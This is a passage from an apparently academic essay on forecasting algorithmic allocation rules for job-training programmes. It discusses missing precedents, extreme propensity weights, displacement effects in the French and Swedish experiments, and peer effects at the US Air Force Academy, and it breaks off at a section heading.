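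Suppose the toy service adopts the Flemish-style rule and later considers the Austrian-style one, using only records from the Flemish years. The Austrian-style rule would train two-thirds of the women with low schooling and no care duties, who never got the programme in those years. It would also exclude all women with low schooling and care duties, who always got it. These unprecedented combinations would cover 73% of women, so the forecast rate for all women could be anywhere from 11% to 84%. Records from the original random rule gave a forecast of exactly 58%. The service would therefore lack the evidence to judge the second reform unless it went back to those older records and assumed that the programme still worked as it did then. Zezulka and Genin recommend designing algorithmic policies so that they can be evaluated afterwards, for example by leaving part of the allocation to chance.

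Sometimes a service can forecast the effect of moving a cut-off in one direction but not the other. Suppose the old rule held a lottery for the course among people with risk scores above 60%. Raising the cut-off to 70% has a precedent, because some people with scores between 60% and 70% lost the lottery and went without the course. Lowering it to 50% is unprecedented, because nobody with a score between 50% and 60% took the course. If the old rule trained everyone above 60%, moving the cut-off either way is unprecedented.

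### When precedents exist but are few

Any propensity above zero satisfies the condition, but very small propensities still cause problems. In the Swiss records, about 1.3% of people (858 of 64,296) took vocational training, so each trainee's prediction error typically gets a weight of about 75.

In a group of 500 similar people with this propensity, six or seven would have taken the training. If one of them had become long-term unemployed instead of finding a job, the group's estimated risk with training would be 75 × 100/500 = 15 points higher, which is more than the training's estimated average effect of 11 points.

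One unusual case can distort the estimates far more. If a caseworker made an exception for somebody whose propensity was 0.1%, that person would have a weight of 1,000. Their outcome alone could move the group's estimate by 200 points and the average over all 64,296 people by 1.6 points.

Collecting more data may not help. Susmann and colleagues simulated thousands of datasets in which some people had extreme propensities. When they increased the number of people per dataset from 100 to 1,000, the mean width of the usual 95% interval for the average effect rose from 52 points to 90. The median width fell from 41 points to 19, so a typical dataset became more informative. But larger datasets were also more likely to include someone with an enormous weight, which made the interval useless.

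A small propensity can also be hard to distinguish from zero. Among 50 people who each have a 1.3% chance of vocational training, there is about an even chance that none of them takes it. The analyst would have to ask caseworkers or read the eligibility rules to find out whether such people were excluded.

Assigning everyone to the programme with the best estimated effect sends people to the programmes with the least data. In the Swiss simulation, the courses with the best average estimates also had few participants, and choosing by the best estimate favours the noisiest estimates. The simulated rules also depart from caseworkers' past decisions. They send more women to vocational training, although only about 1% of women had taken it, compared with 1.6% of men. Foreign nationals, who have the largest predicted gains, had even fewer precedents in computer courses, which only about 190 of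 them (0.8%) had taken.

Susmann and colleagues suggest treating very rare assignments as if they had no precedent. The analyst chooses a threshold for the propensity, estimates effects as usual where the data are good, and allows for any outcome where they are not. The method worked well on a much-studied dataset of 5,735 hospital patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the heart within a day of admission. The usual interval for the effect on 30-day survival ran from −100 to +100 points, which covers every possible value. With the threshold, the interval narrowed to a reduction of 3 to 10 points, assuming that the 72 recorded covariates captured every relevant difference between the patients. The interval could be this narrow because only a few patients had extreme propensities.

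We can use the same idea to roughly check the Swiss forecast by treating all 869 places in vocational and computer courses as unprecedented. These places go to 2.7% of the people in the simulation, so the range for the overall rate is 2.7 points wide, about the same as the predicted improvement of 2.8 points. With five times as many places, the range is 13.5 points wide, twice the predicted improvement. This is very pessimistic, since hundreds of people have taken these courses, but it shows how much of the forecast depends on them.

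### More covariates, fewer precedents

Researchers often defend Unconfoundedness on the grounds that their data record a lot about each person. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that this makes overlap less plausible. The more an analyst knows about people, the better she can predict who got the programme. If she can predict it perfectly, nobody who got the programme matches anyone who didn't on all the recorded characteristics.

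Suppose the small job service had recorded the motivation that guided its caseworkers. The analyst could then have adjusted for it, and Unconfoundedness would have held. But she would also have seen that none of the 300 less motivated people with patchy records had ever taken the course, although the new rule would give it to 150 of them. She would still have had no data on how such people fare after the course, so she would have forecast a range, from 31.7% to 46.7%. This contains the true 39.8% but doesn't show whether the reform is an improvement. I think the range is still better than her wrong forecast of 38%.

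D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap becomes a demanding condition when there are many covariates. Suppose every propensity lies between η and 1 − η, which is called strict overlap. Then the best guess about whether somebody got the programme is right with probability at most 1 − η, however many covariates the analyst uses. But each covariate that differs a little between treated and untreated people usually adds some information, and hundreds of them together can make the guess almost certain to be right. With this many covariates, strict overlap can therefore hold only if most of them hardly differ between the two groups or largely repeat one another.

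A common response, called trimming, is to drop people with extreme propensities. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of people with propensities between 10% and 90% is at most ten times the error rate of the best predictor of who gets treated. For Swiss vocational training, guessing that nobody took it is wrong 1.3% of the time, so at most 13% of job seekers can be in that range. Trimming to it would discard at least 87% of them.

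They suggest looking instead for ways to remove information from the covariates while preserving Unconfoundedness. For example, if distance to the training centre predicts who takes a course but doesn't affect who finds a job, leaving it out improves overlap without violating Unconfoundedness. But it is hard to know that distance has no other connection with the outcome, since people who live far from the training centre may also live far from employers.

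### Forecasting with missing precedents

The safest option is to restrict the new rule to assignments that have precedents. Trimming the data while leaving the rule unchanged would instead yield a forecast for only some of the people the rule affects. However, restricting the rule gives up part of the reform and can perpetuate past exclusions. If no woman has ever taken a course, for example, the restricted rule will not admit any. A service could first admit a few women to create precedents. Other exclusions make sense. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it is philosophically difficult even to think about potential outcomes for people who could never have received a treatment. For instance, it is unclear what it would mean for someone who speaks no German to complete a course taught in German.

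Susmann and colleagues mention another approach, by Edward Kennedy (2019), which shifts existing propensities by multiplying each person's odds of getting the programme by a fixed factor. A propensity of zero therefore stays at zero. If the small job service doubles the odds for people with patchy records, their propensity rises from 12.5% to 22.2%, and the largest weight in the forecast is 1.8 instead of 4. Taking the 39 extra places from people with steady records would lower the overall rate from 39.5% to 39.1%. This forecast is more reliable, but the reform it covers prevents about four cases of long-term unemployment instead of fifteen.

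Khan and colleagues keep the proposed rule and add the assumption that people with similar covariates have similar risks. Suppose the course was open only to people up to the age of 50, and 50-year-olds who took it had a 40% risk. If the risk changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, a 55-year-old on the course has a risk between 35% and 45%. If it can change by two points per year, the range is 30% to 50%. In general, each precedent limits the unknown risk to its own risk plus or minus L times the distance between the two people, where L is the fastest change allowed. The analyst then takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all precedents.

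Khan and colleagues tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured articles at random, so they could estimate the true click rates. They kept only visits that fitted a stricter rule, under which users who seemed unlikely to click saw only the more promising articles. From these visits they forecast click rates under lower cut-offs, which left between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits without precedent. A model that extrapolated overestimated the clicks. With L set to 1, the ranges for the click rate were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than with no smoothness assumption. That value still allows the click rate to go from 0 to 100% across the full range of a single characteristic.

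The method requires choosing L. The records give only a minimum for it, because risk may change faster among people who have never had the programme. Khan and colleagues therefore advise working backwards from the decision. Suppose extending the course to 55-year-olds is worthwhile only if their risk stays below 48%. The director can then ask people who know the labour market whether the risk could rise by 1.6 points or more per year after 50. The method is much less useful for the course that no woman has taken, because sex, unlike age, does not vary in small steps. It also gives wide ranges when there are many covariates, because most people are then far apart.

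*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) extends this approach to treatments that come in amounts, such as hours of training. It separates the part of the new policy that has adequate data from the part that doesn't, and uses a smoothness assumption to bound outcomes in the latter.

Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and Jiang (2021) use a similar assumption to choose a new rule. They apply it to pretrial risk assessment, where a fixed formula gives the judge the same recommendation for all defendants with the same record. They compare possible rules by their worst cases and depart from the existing formula only where a change would be better even under a pessimistic extrapolation, so they may end up changing nothing. Khan and colleagues found that this method's ranges were 40% to 50% wider than their own in one test, and consider such ranges too wide to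 forecast the outcome of a particular rule.

All of these methods deal with missing precedents for particular kinds of people. In the small job service, everyone who would get the course under the new rule has a precedent, because 50 people with patchy records took it last year. But the service has never trained 200 such people in the same year. The new rule still satisfies No Unprecedented Decisions, because the condition requires only that people of the same kind have had the programme before, regardless of how many take it together.

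## Stable effects and the number of people treated

Under the new rule, 200 people with patchy records would look for work after taking the course, instead of 50. To forecast the result from last year's rates of 40% and 60%, the director needs to assume stable CATE, which holds both potential outcomes fixed, not only the difference between them. Anything that changes either outcome violates this assumption, such as a recession, people's reactions to the rule itself, or a change in how many others get the programme. Zezulka and Genin explicitly assume that effects don't depend on the number of places, but add that this could be false if a programme works mainly by helping some people in ways that make others worse off.

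### When one person's gain is another's loss

In the 2023 toy model, the average risk of long-term unemployment is 58% without the programme and 38% with it, and a random 40% of people get it. Suppose the programme only helps people get ahead of others in the queue for a fixed number of jobs. Everybody's risk, treated or not, then rises by 0.2 times the share treated. The old figures already include 8 points from this effect. If the service doubles the places to cover 80% of people, everybody's risk rises by another 8 points.

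| | 40% treated | 80% treated, forecast by Theorem 1 | 80% treated, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the programme | 58% | 58% | 66% |
| Risk with the programme | 38% | 38% | 46% |
| Difference in points | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Overall rate | 50% | 42% | 50% |

The programme still lowers a participant's risk by 20 points, so anyone offered a place should take it. But doubling the number of places brings no overall improvement, although the theorem predicted one of 8 points.

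Forecasting only the difference between two rules doesn't solve this problem, because the untreated risk must be the same under both rules, as in the recession example. Here the average untreated risk is 58% under one rule and 66% under the other, and the formula again gives 8 points.

Keeping the number of places constant may not be enough either. By its CATE figures, the small job service's old rule prevents 25 cases of long-term unemployment a year and its new rule prevents 40. Suppose that half of these gains come at the expense of other people on the register. The extra 15 cases prevented then cause 7.5 cases elsewhere, and the overall rate falls from 39.5% to 38.75% instead of 38%. In general, if a share δ of the gains comes at other registered people's expense,

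actual change = (1 − δ) · forecast change.

In the extended toy model, δ is 1.

The German and later Swiss reallocation studies defended their forecasts by pointing out that the programmes were small relative to the labour market. That is a better defence of the estimated effects than of the forecasts. If the toy service treated only 10 people out of 1,000, everybody's risk would rise by 0.2 points, which no study could detect. The programme would appear to prevent two cases among the ten participants, which is the correct effect of having a place rather than not having one. But a rise of 0.2 points among 1,000 people is also two cases, so the loss from a small programme can cancel the whole gain even though it is spread more thinly.

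### Related conditions in statistics and economics

Stable CATE most closely resembles the no-interference part of Donald Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), under which a person's potential outcome depends only on their own treatment. David Cox first formalised this condition in 1958, according to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026). The other part of SUTVA rules out hidden variations in the treatment. Researchers normally use SUTVA to interpret data from one regime, whereas stable CATE concerns two. Without interference, a change in who else gets the programme can't affect a person's outcome, but a recession still can. Interference doesn't harm a forecast if it is equally strong under both rules, as in the extended toy model when 40% of people are treated before and after.

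James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil use the term policy invariance for the assumption that a person's outcome under a given treatment does not depend on which policy led to that treatment. This is almost the same as stable CATE, except that it concerns individuals rather than distributions among people with the same covariates.

Trygve Haavelmo discussed a more general property, autonomy, in 1944. His example was the relation between how far a driver presses a car's throttle and how fast the car goes on a flat, dry road. Someone could measure this relation very accurately, but it would stop holding as soon as a part of the engine changed. A relation is more autonomous the more such changes it survives. Similarly, last year's 40% and 60% may depend on how many people took the course when the service recorded them.

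Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to economic policy in 1976. He held that relations estimated under one policy change under another policy because people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do. Displacement doesn't require a change in expectations. In the extended toy model, the forecast fails even when everyone searches exactly as before.

### The French experiment

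The best-known evidence on displacement comes from *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012), a study of a French programme for people under 30 who had at least a two-year college degree and had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant a personal adviser, who was supposed to meet them weekly and look for suitable vacancies. An agency received 25% of its fee when a person enrolled, 40% if they signed a job contract of at least six months, and the remaining 35% if they were still employed six months later.

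Crépon and colleagues randomised twice so that they could detect any loss to untreated people. An ordinary trial couldn't have done this, because it would have compared treated and untreated people in the same places. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly chose which market would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible people. They then randomly selected the people who would receive the offer. This let them compare people left out in markets that had the programme with people in markets that didn't.

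The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. The table shows effects on the chance of having a long-term job eight months later. A long-term job is one with a permanent contract or a contract of at least six months. In markets without the programme, 37.6% of these people had a long-term job.

| Effect in percentage points | Everyone | Men | Women | Weak markets | Other markets |
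|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the programme, compared with others in the same markets | +2.5 | +3.7 | +1.9 | +6.6 | +1.5 |
| Not offered it, compared with people in markets without it | −2.1 | −4.3 | −1.0 | −7.7 | −0.9 |
| Offered it, compared with people in markets without it | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

An analyst with data only from markets that had the programme would have seen the first row and concluded that the programme worked. The third row suggests that people offered the programme were hardly better off than if it had never existed, because most of their apparent advantage came from people who were not offered it doing worse.

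The loss was greatest where jobs were scarce. In "weak markets", men who weren't offered the programme lost 14.4 points. These markets are areas with above-median unemployment, and the figure covers only people who entered the experiment between April and July 2008 and so were looking for work as the recession arrived. The loss also seems to have been larger in occupations where people competed mainly with other graduates. Untreated people's chance of a fixed-term contract of at least six months fell by 4 points in these occupations, compared with 1.3 overall, but long-term jobs as a whole did not show this pattern. Crépon and colleagues did not expect the difference between men and women and have no firm explanation for it.

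Only 43% of the people offered a place enrolled, so the effects per participant are larger than the effects per offer. Per 1,000 people, participants found 57 more long-term jobs than untreated people nearby, but only 36 more than people in markets without the programme. For every 1,000 participants there were about 2,300 eligible non-participants in the same areas, who together found 48 fewer jobs than they would have without the programme. The net result was a loss of 12 jobs, although Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative figure too seriously. In the earlier formula, the apparent gain was 57 and the losses were 69 (48 among non-participants and 21 among participants), so δ was about 1.2.

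The 2.1-point loss has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is so imprecise that the data are compatible with anything from no displacement to far more than full displacement. For long-term jobs, untreated people lost 1.2 points in the 25% markets, 2.6 in the 50% markets and 3.9 in the 75% markets, which is close to the straight line in the extended toy model. But none of these figures is statistically significant, and in the 100% markets eligible people did 2 points better than in markets without the programme. They should have done worse if the loss kept growing with the share treated. The effect is hard to measure partly because eligible people made up on average only 19% of young job seekers in their occupation, so the share of young job seekers offered the programme was less than 10 points higher in the 75% markets than in the 25% markets. The data also exclude any ineligible people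 who lost out to participants.

Any gains from the programme were also temporary. After 12 months, people offered it were no more likely to have a long-term job than those who weren't.

Crépon and colleagues explain displacement with a model in which an untreated job seeker finds work at the rate f(θ) and a treated one at the rate e · f(θ). Here θ is the number of vacancies per unit of search effort, and e, which is greater than 1, is the factor by which counselling multiplies the productivity of a person's search. Treating more people increases the total effective effort. If firms respond by opening enough new vacancies to keep θ constant, nobody loses. Otherwise θ falls, and everyone finds work more slowly. A treated person still finds work e times as fast as an untreated one, however many people the programme reaches, so comparing the two would never reveal this slowdown. In a weak market,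 a shortage of jobs limits employment more than poor searching does, so the treated mostly gain by taking jobs that others would have got.

### Displacement in other countries and programmes

A Swedish experiment with the same two-level design supports the French result. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2025) found that job search assistance lowered unemployment among the treated but displaced others. The 2019 version described the displacement as substantial. The assistance worked because caseworkers passed on vacancies, which helped job seekers apply earlier to the jobs most relevant to them. This could hurt slower applicants for the same jobs. Cheung and colleagues add that the overall assessment of the assistance depends on how the displacement affects the labour market and how firms react.

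Crépon and colleagues summarise earlier evidence, which is mixed. Comparisons of Danish counties with and without a trial of job search assistance showed signs of substantial losses to untreated people. In France, the effect of training on young unemployed people shrank as the treated share of the local market grew. But a study of Britain's New Deal for Young Unemployed found no significant effect on untreated people in the areas it covered, and an experiment in an online marketplace found little displacement. Crépon and colleagues point out that the number of people treated in each market was not set at random in such studies. Areas with many participants may have differed from the others even without the programmes.

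*Long-Term Unemployed hirings* (2018) tests for displacement caused by an Italian hiring subsidy, Law 407/90. If firms had passed over people just short of qualifying, or had waited until they qualified, hirings just below the threshold should have dipped. The tests detected no such dip in any year. This is good evidence against this kind of displacement, but the tests would not detect losses spread over all job seekers.

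The word "displacement" can cause confusion when comparing studies. *Macroeconomic Effects of Active Labour Market Policies* (2022) notes that some economists use it only for the crowding out of regular jobs through competition between firms, and describes this effect as particularly relevant for wage subsidies. A subsidised firm can undercut a rival, which then employs fewer people. This is a reason to be extra cautious about the Swiss rule that would give 99.7% of permanent residents a wage subsidy.

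### Courses that get worse as they grow

Stable CATE can also fail because expanding a programme can change how well it works. Suppose the small job service expands its course from 200 to 300 places, all for people with patchy records. It hires less experienced teachers for the extra places, and they lower their 100 students' risk by 10 points instead of 20. The forecast from Theorem 1 is a rate of 45% for the group, but the actual rate is 47.5%.

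Here the untreated risk stays at 60%, while the average risk with the course rises from 40% to 43.3%. A director could detect the decline by comparing trained and untrained people after the expansion, because the difference in their risks shrinks from 20 points to 16.7. With displacement, that difference can stay the same while both risks rise. Worse counselling by the private agencies also can't easily explain the French losses among people not offered the programme, since the agencies didn't counsel them.

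The French programme shows how much a service can depend on staffing. In a presentation of the study, Crépon and colleagues reported that each caseworker had 30 job seekers instead of the usual 120. At that ratio, a service with 1,000 clients would need about 33 caseworkers instead of 8. If it expanded the programme without hiring anyone, it would soon offer something close to the ordinary service.

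Even at the original scale, delivery fell well short of the plan. People offered the programme reported about 4 meetings with an adviser over eight months, compared with 3.4 for those not offered it. Since 43% enrolled, that is roughly 1.4 extra meetings per participant, in a programme that promised one a week. Some participants will have found work quickly and needed fewer meetings, but that can hardly explain such a large shortfall. In July 2008, the ministry put out a more profitable counselling contract. Crépon and colleagues report that the agencies turned to it and all but stopped delivering the experimental programme, so people selected for the programme weren't enrolled. The analysis had to leave out later cohorts.

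This evidence is indirect, because nobody varied the programme's size to measure the effect on its quality. Growth could also improve a course, for example by letting a service teach beginners and advanced students separately.

Longer queues are another drawback of expansion, and the outcome measure in the Swiss case study would partly miss them because it counts twelve months of unemployment from the start of the programme, not from registration. If people waited three extra months for a place and then found work eleven months after starting, the forecast would still count them as successes.

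### Five times as many places in Switzerland

In Zezulka and Genin's simulation, the extra places lower forecast long-term unemployment by 4 percentage points, or about 1,290 people, under the Flemish-style rule with the best estimated programmes. If half of the participants' gains came at the expense of other job seekers, the reduction would be 2 points. At the French point estimate for δ, the extra places would slightly increase long-term unemployment.

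I doubt that the French figure applies directly. Switzerland had an unemployment rate of about 4%, compared with 8.2% in the stronger French markets and 11% in the weak ones, and displacement should be less severe where jobs are easier to find. The French programme also only helped people search for jobs. A vocational course may give someone skills that employers can't otherwise find, so that person might fill a job that would have stayed vacant. But that advantage depends on the skill remaining scarce. If computer courses worked in 2003 because few job seekers had basic computer skills, the last participants in a fivefold expansion would probably gain less than the first.

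Lower quality would reduce the improvement further. Going by the average effects, the extra vocational and computer places account for about 1.2 of the 4 points, if all are filled. If new teachers were half as effective as the existing ones, the improvement would shrink by 0.6 points. That is a modest share of the total, but it comes from the part of the forecast based on average effects, which are easier to estimate than differences between individuals.

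The forecast for the gender gap may be more reliable than the forecast for the overall rate. If displacement raises everyone's risk by the same amount, the gap stays the same. Zezulka and Genin's main result, that the gap shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.9, could then be right even though the predicted rates for women and men were both wrong. The result would be wrong if women mostly compete with women and men with men. Women gain more from the extra places, so they would also lose more from displacement, and the gap would narrow by less than predicted.

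The comparison between the Flemish-style and Austrian-style rules is fairly safe for a similar reason, since both fill the same number of places. Comparing different capacities is much riskier. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* encourages planners to make that comparison by simulating what a programme would achieve if it served more people, and suggests that expansion may do far more good than better targeting. In its model, the value of serving one person doesn't depend on how many others the programme serves, and the planner chooses the programme's quality separately from its size. In a real service, stretching the staff to serve more people also lowers quality.

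### Forecasts that depend on the share treated

One remedy is to let each potential outcome depend on two things, a person's own programme d and the share s of people treated in their labour market. If s′ is the share under the new rule, and the same in every market, the theorem becomes

P_post(Y = y | a) = Σ P_pre(Y = y | a, x, d, s′) · P_pre(x | a) · P_post(d | a, x).

The first factor is now the outcome rate among past recipients in markets that already treated a share s′. Suppose the toy service has always treated 40% of people in most towns and 80% in one. To forecast an expansion to 80%, the analyst would use that town's rates of 66% and 46% instead of 58% and 38%, and would correctly predict an overall rate of 50%.

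This replaces one strong assumption with several that are easier to examine. The old records must include markets where the share treated was close to s′, so the share now needs a precedent as well as the person. Those markets must otherwise resemble the rest, which is why the French study chose the shares at random. People in one market must not compete with people in another, which statisticians call partial interference. The share must also capture everything about other people's treatment that affects a person's outcome. Celli and colleagues stress that researchers rarely observe who affects whom, and that distance and administrative borders are only proxies for it. In the French case, a graduate looking for a teaching job may compete with other graduates across the region but with none of the young people at the same local office.

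A service with a single labour market has no variation in s to learn from, and a randomised trial within that market would not create any. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (Menzel, 2025) examines this problem for outcomes that people determine jointly, as in a market. An experiment can still show how outcomes differ between treated and untreated people under the assignment that took place. But these effects may be different under another assignment, and a single experiment cannot show the influence of a feature that is the same for everyone in it, such as the overall share treated.

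After an expansion, a service could compare total unemployment with a forecast of what it would have been without the expansion, which avoids having to work out who affects whom. Celli and colleagues show that this comparison can identify a policy's total effect even if the policy affects everybody and leaves no unaffected comparison group. The forecast has to be right about the trend without the expansion, which becomes less plausible as time passes. The method can help a director predict the result of an expansion only if the service has expanded before.

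### Rerunning the mechanism for Chilean schools

The alternative is to model how people's choices combine to produce the outcome. This is easiest when a known procedure combines them. In Chile, a central algorithm assigns children to public schools based on families' ranked lists and schools' priority scores. In *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, Munro (2026) asks how many more low-income families would get a place at a good school if all of them knew about the government's information on school quality.

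Informed families rank good schools higher, but those schools don't gain any places. Suppose a school has 50 places and information raises the number of applicants from 100 to 150. The school still admits 50 children, but its cutoff, the lowest priority score it admits, goes up. An informed family therefore does well partly because other families are uninformed.

1. Estimate, from families with the same covariates, what lists they would submit with and without the information.
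2. Find the cutoffs at which the schools would be exactly full if everyone submitted the informed lists, and do the same for the uninformed ones.
3. Compare the places that low-income families get at the two sets of cutoffs.

In a comparison that ignores competition for places, information appears to raise low-income families' access to good schools by 1.5 percentage points. The estimate falls to 0.7 points once the cutoffs adjust. The best targeting rule that Munro considers raises access by 1 point, so informing some families would raise access more than informing all of them. The data are observational, and the treatment is whether families reported knowing about the information, so the estimates depend on unconfoundedness.

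Munro still assumes stability, but of families' lists rather than of outcomes. The list a family submits when it has the information must not depend on how many other families have it. This is plausible for the Chilean procedure because no family can do better by misreporting its preferences. The assumption would fail if informed families told their neighbours, or if the procedure gave families a reason to adjust their lists to the competition.

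A job service could use this approach for places on oversubscribed courses, if a central procedure assigned them. The approach is harder to apply to jobs, because employers decide how many vacancies to open and whom to hire, and there is no algorithm for an analyst to rerun. Munro notes that related methods for markets without a central mechanism need more complicated experiments, in which prices vary at random, and can predict only the effects of small changes from the current situation. A fivefold expansion is much too large a change for these methods.

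## Stable effects and people's responses to the new rule

The small job service's new rule keeps the number of places at 200, so none of the problems of expansion arise. But it fills the course with different people. Three-quarters of participants had steady work records under the old rule, and none do under the new rule. Participants, the people left out and employers may respond to this. If their responses change anyone's outcome with or without the course, Stable CATE fails even though the course and its size are the same.

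### An experiment at the US Air Force Academy

The US Air Force Academy divides its new students into squadrons of about 30. Members of a squadron live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have limited contact with other students in their first year. All first-year students take the same courses and exams. For years the Academy had assigned students to squadrons at random, so its records were unusually good evidence on how students affect each other's grades.

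Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, used the records of 7,160 students from six graduating classes. They divided students into thirds by the grades predicted from their backgrounds. The weakest third did better when more of their squadron-mates had top-quarter verbal scores on the SAT, a college admission test. Increasing the share of such squadron-mates by ten percentage points raised a weak student's average grade by about 0.046 points, compared with a typical average of 2.8. The other two thirds showed no clear effect, so it seemed possible to help the weakest students without harming anyone. The Academy's leaders wanted to do this because about a fifth of students were on academic probation.

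The experiment covered the 2,705 students who entered in 2007 and 2008. Half of them, chosen at random, went into squadrons that the Academy filled at random, as before. An algorithm composed the squadrons for the other half to maximize the number of high-verbal squadron-mates for the weak student who had the fewest. It grouped weak students with strong ones and put most of the middle third in separate squadrons. On average, 38% of a weak student's squadron-mates now had high verbal scores, compared with 28% in the old records. The final comparison covers 1,219 students in designed squadrons and 1,228 in random ones.

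| Students, by predicted grades | Forecast change in average grade | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The weakest third of students, whom the Academy wanted to help, did worse, and the middle third gained. The loss among the weakest is only marginally significant (p = 0.055), but chance is unlikely to explain why the result differed from the forecast. When Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times, assuming their estimates were right, the weakest third did worse in only 39 runs.

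The designed squadrons may have failed because weak students in them tended more strongly to choose company like themselves. Carrell and colleagues later asked the students whom they had studied with and spent free time with in their first year, and about a quarter gave usable answers. Among weak students, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the random ones. Choosing partners at random would have raised this share by 12.5 points, because the designed squadrons contained more weak students. The rest reflects a stronger tendency to choose similar people. The pattern was clearer for friends. Random choice would have raised the share of friends with high verbal scores by 11 points, but it hardly rose.

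These are recollections from a minority of students, but the Academy's roommate records for one of the two classes are consistent with them. In the second semester, when students had some choice of roommate, weak students in designed squadrons were 9.5 percentage points less likely to room with strong ones than weak students elsewhere were. The make-up of the squadrons explains only about half of that difference.

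### Unstable effects or missing precedents?

The Academy had assigned students at random, so the old estimates were not confounded. They had not gone out of date either, since in the squadrons that the Academy filled at random during the experiment, high-verbal squadron-mates seemed to help weak students at least as much as before. The forecast from those squadrons alone would have been a gain of 0.067 points for the weakest third.

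Which premise failed depends on how we describe the programme. If it is "a squadron where 38% of the others have high verbal scores", Stable CATE failed. This programme had precedents, since the share had reached 50% for some weak students in the old records. But the old squadrons also contained plenty of middling students, and the same share of high-verbal squadron-mates had a different effect without them. If the programme is instead "a squadron with about 15 weak students, about 15 strong ones and hardly anyone in between", the new rule came close to violating No Unprecedented Decisions, because almost nobody had ever been in such a squadron.

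Booij, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2015) favour the second description in *Ability Peer Effects in University*. They attribute the Academy's failure to extrapolating beyond the available data, a problem their own experiment in Amsterdam avoided. They assigned 1,876 economics students to 48 tutorial groups, deliberately making some all weak, some all strong and others mixed in various proportions. The average ability of a group ranged from 1 standard deviation below the overall mean to 1.6 above it, whereas random assignment would have kept 95% of groups within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean.

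Booij and colleagues fitted a single model to all the groups and used it to predict the effects of the Academy's arrangement. Compared with random mixing, it predicted a change in first-year credits of −0.03 standard deviations for the weakest third, +0.18 for the middle and +0.01 for the strongest. The Academy's changes in grades were about −0.10, +0.13 and −0.02 standard deviations. Students in Amsterdam were also free to choose their company within a group, so the model's estimates already include the results of those choices. The Academy could therefore have used a fixed relation between a group's make-up and its members' results to anticipate the loss for its weakest students, if its records had covered a wide enough range of groups. The evidence would have been weak, however, because the predicted loss is small enough that it could be due to chance, and other ways of describing a group's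 make-up gave different results.

The Academy's old records contain some evidence against this reading. By chance, a few squadrons had both many weak and many strong students. Carrell and colleagues defined such squadrons in five ways, and under four of the definitions weak students did slightly better in them than elsewhere. If only the make-up of a squadron mattered, the weak students should have done worse. But none of these differences is statistically significant, and the strictest definition covers only about four squadrons. Carrell and colleagues also concede that weak students may have needed students in the middle third in order to benefit from strong ones.

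In the working-paper version, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2011) compare their result to the Lucas critique and to a wartime mistake by Milton Friedman. Friedman, who knew no metallurgy, used a regression to propose a new alloy, which proved far worse than the alloys in his data. Unlike the people in the Lucas critique, metal does not respond to a policy, so Friedman's mistake was pure extrapolation.

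Both problems can occur together, as they did at the University of Cape Town, which assigned first-year students to dormitories by their school results until 2005 and at random from 2006. Garlick (2016), in *Academic Peer Effects with Different Group Assignment Policies*, estimated from the random years how students in a dormitory affect each other's grades, and used the estimates to predict the effect of assigning students by results. Garlick correctly predicted that this policy had hurt weak students, but underestimated the damage. The paper attributes the underestimate partly to extrapolation and partly to effects that differed between the two policies.

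The distinction affects what a planner does next. Trying out a few unusual squadrons would fill a gap in the data, but it would not be enough to predict outcomes under the new rule if students behaved differently once they knew that the Academy was sorting everyone by ability.

### The same course with different classmates

Suppose the small job service teaches its course in ten classes of 20. Under the old rule, a typical class has 15 people with steady records and five with patchy ones. Under the new rule, all 20 have patchy records. People with patchy records have taken the course before, but never in a class made up entirely of people like them.

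Classmates with steady records may know which firms are hiring, or show others how to handle an interview. Suppose the course itself lowers the risk for people with patchy records by 8 points, and the old mix of classmates lowers it by another 12. Together these make up the 20-point effect in the past data, but only the 8 points remain under the new rule. Overall long-term unemployment is then 40.4%, higher than both the forecast of 38% and the 39.5% before the reform. The effect could also grow, if teachers can concentrate on the difficulties that people with patchy records share. If it grows to 25 points, the overall rate falls to 37%.

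Evidence from education supports both possibilities. According to Booij and colleagues, dividing the Amsterdam students into three levels by ability would raise the weakest third's credits by 0.20 standard deviations and cut their dropout rate by 17 points, compared with random mixing. Weak students in groups of similar ability reported better interactions with other students and participated more actively. In Cape Town, however, living among students with similar results lowered weak students' grades. Brady, Insler and Rahman (2014) examined 22 years of random assignment at the US Naval Academy. They found negative peer effects within companies and described earlier findings as contradictory.

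The mix can also affect the teacher. Booij and colleagues found no sign that tutors adapted their teaching to the group, but Antecol and colleagues found that higher-achieving classes improved teaching performance in mathematics. Job seekers on a vocational course differ from students in many ways, so the director can't predict from these studies how the mix would affect her own course, but they do show that she shouldn't assume it is irrelevant.

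She can still calculate how much the new mix would have to weaken the effect before the reform stopped being worthwhile. If the course lowers the risk by b points in a class where everyone has a patchy record, the overall rate under the new rule is 42 − 0.2b percent, which is below the old 39.5% as long as b is more than 12.5. The reform therefore remains worthwhile unless the new mix removes more than three-eighths of the effect. Teachers who have had classes with unusually many people with patchy records may be able to judge whether that is likely.

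### People who leave before the programme starts

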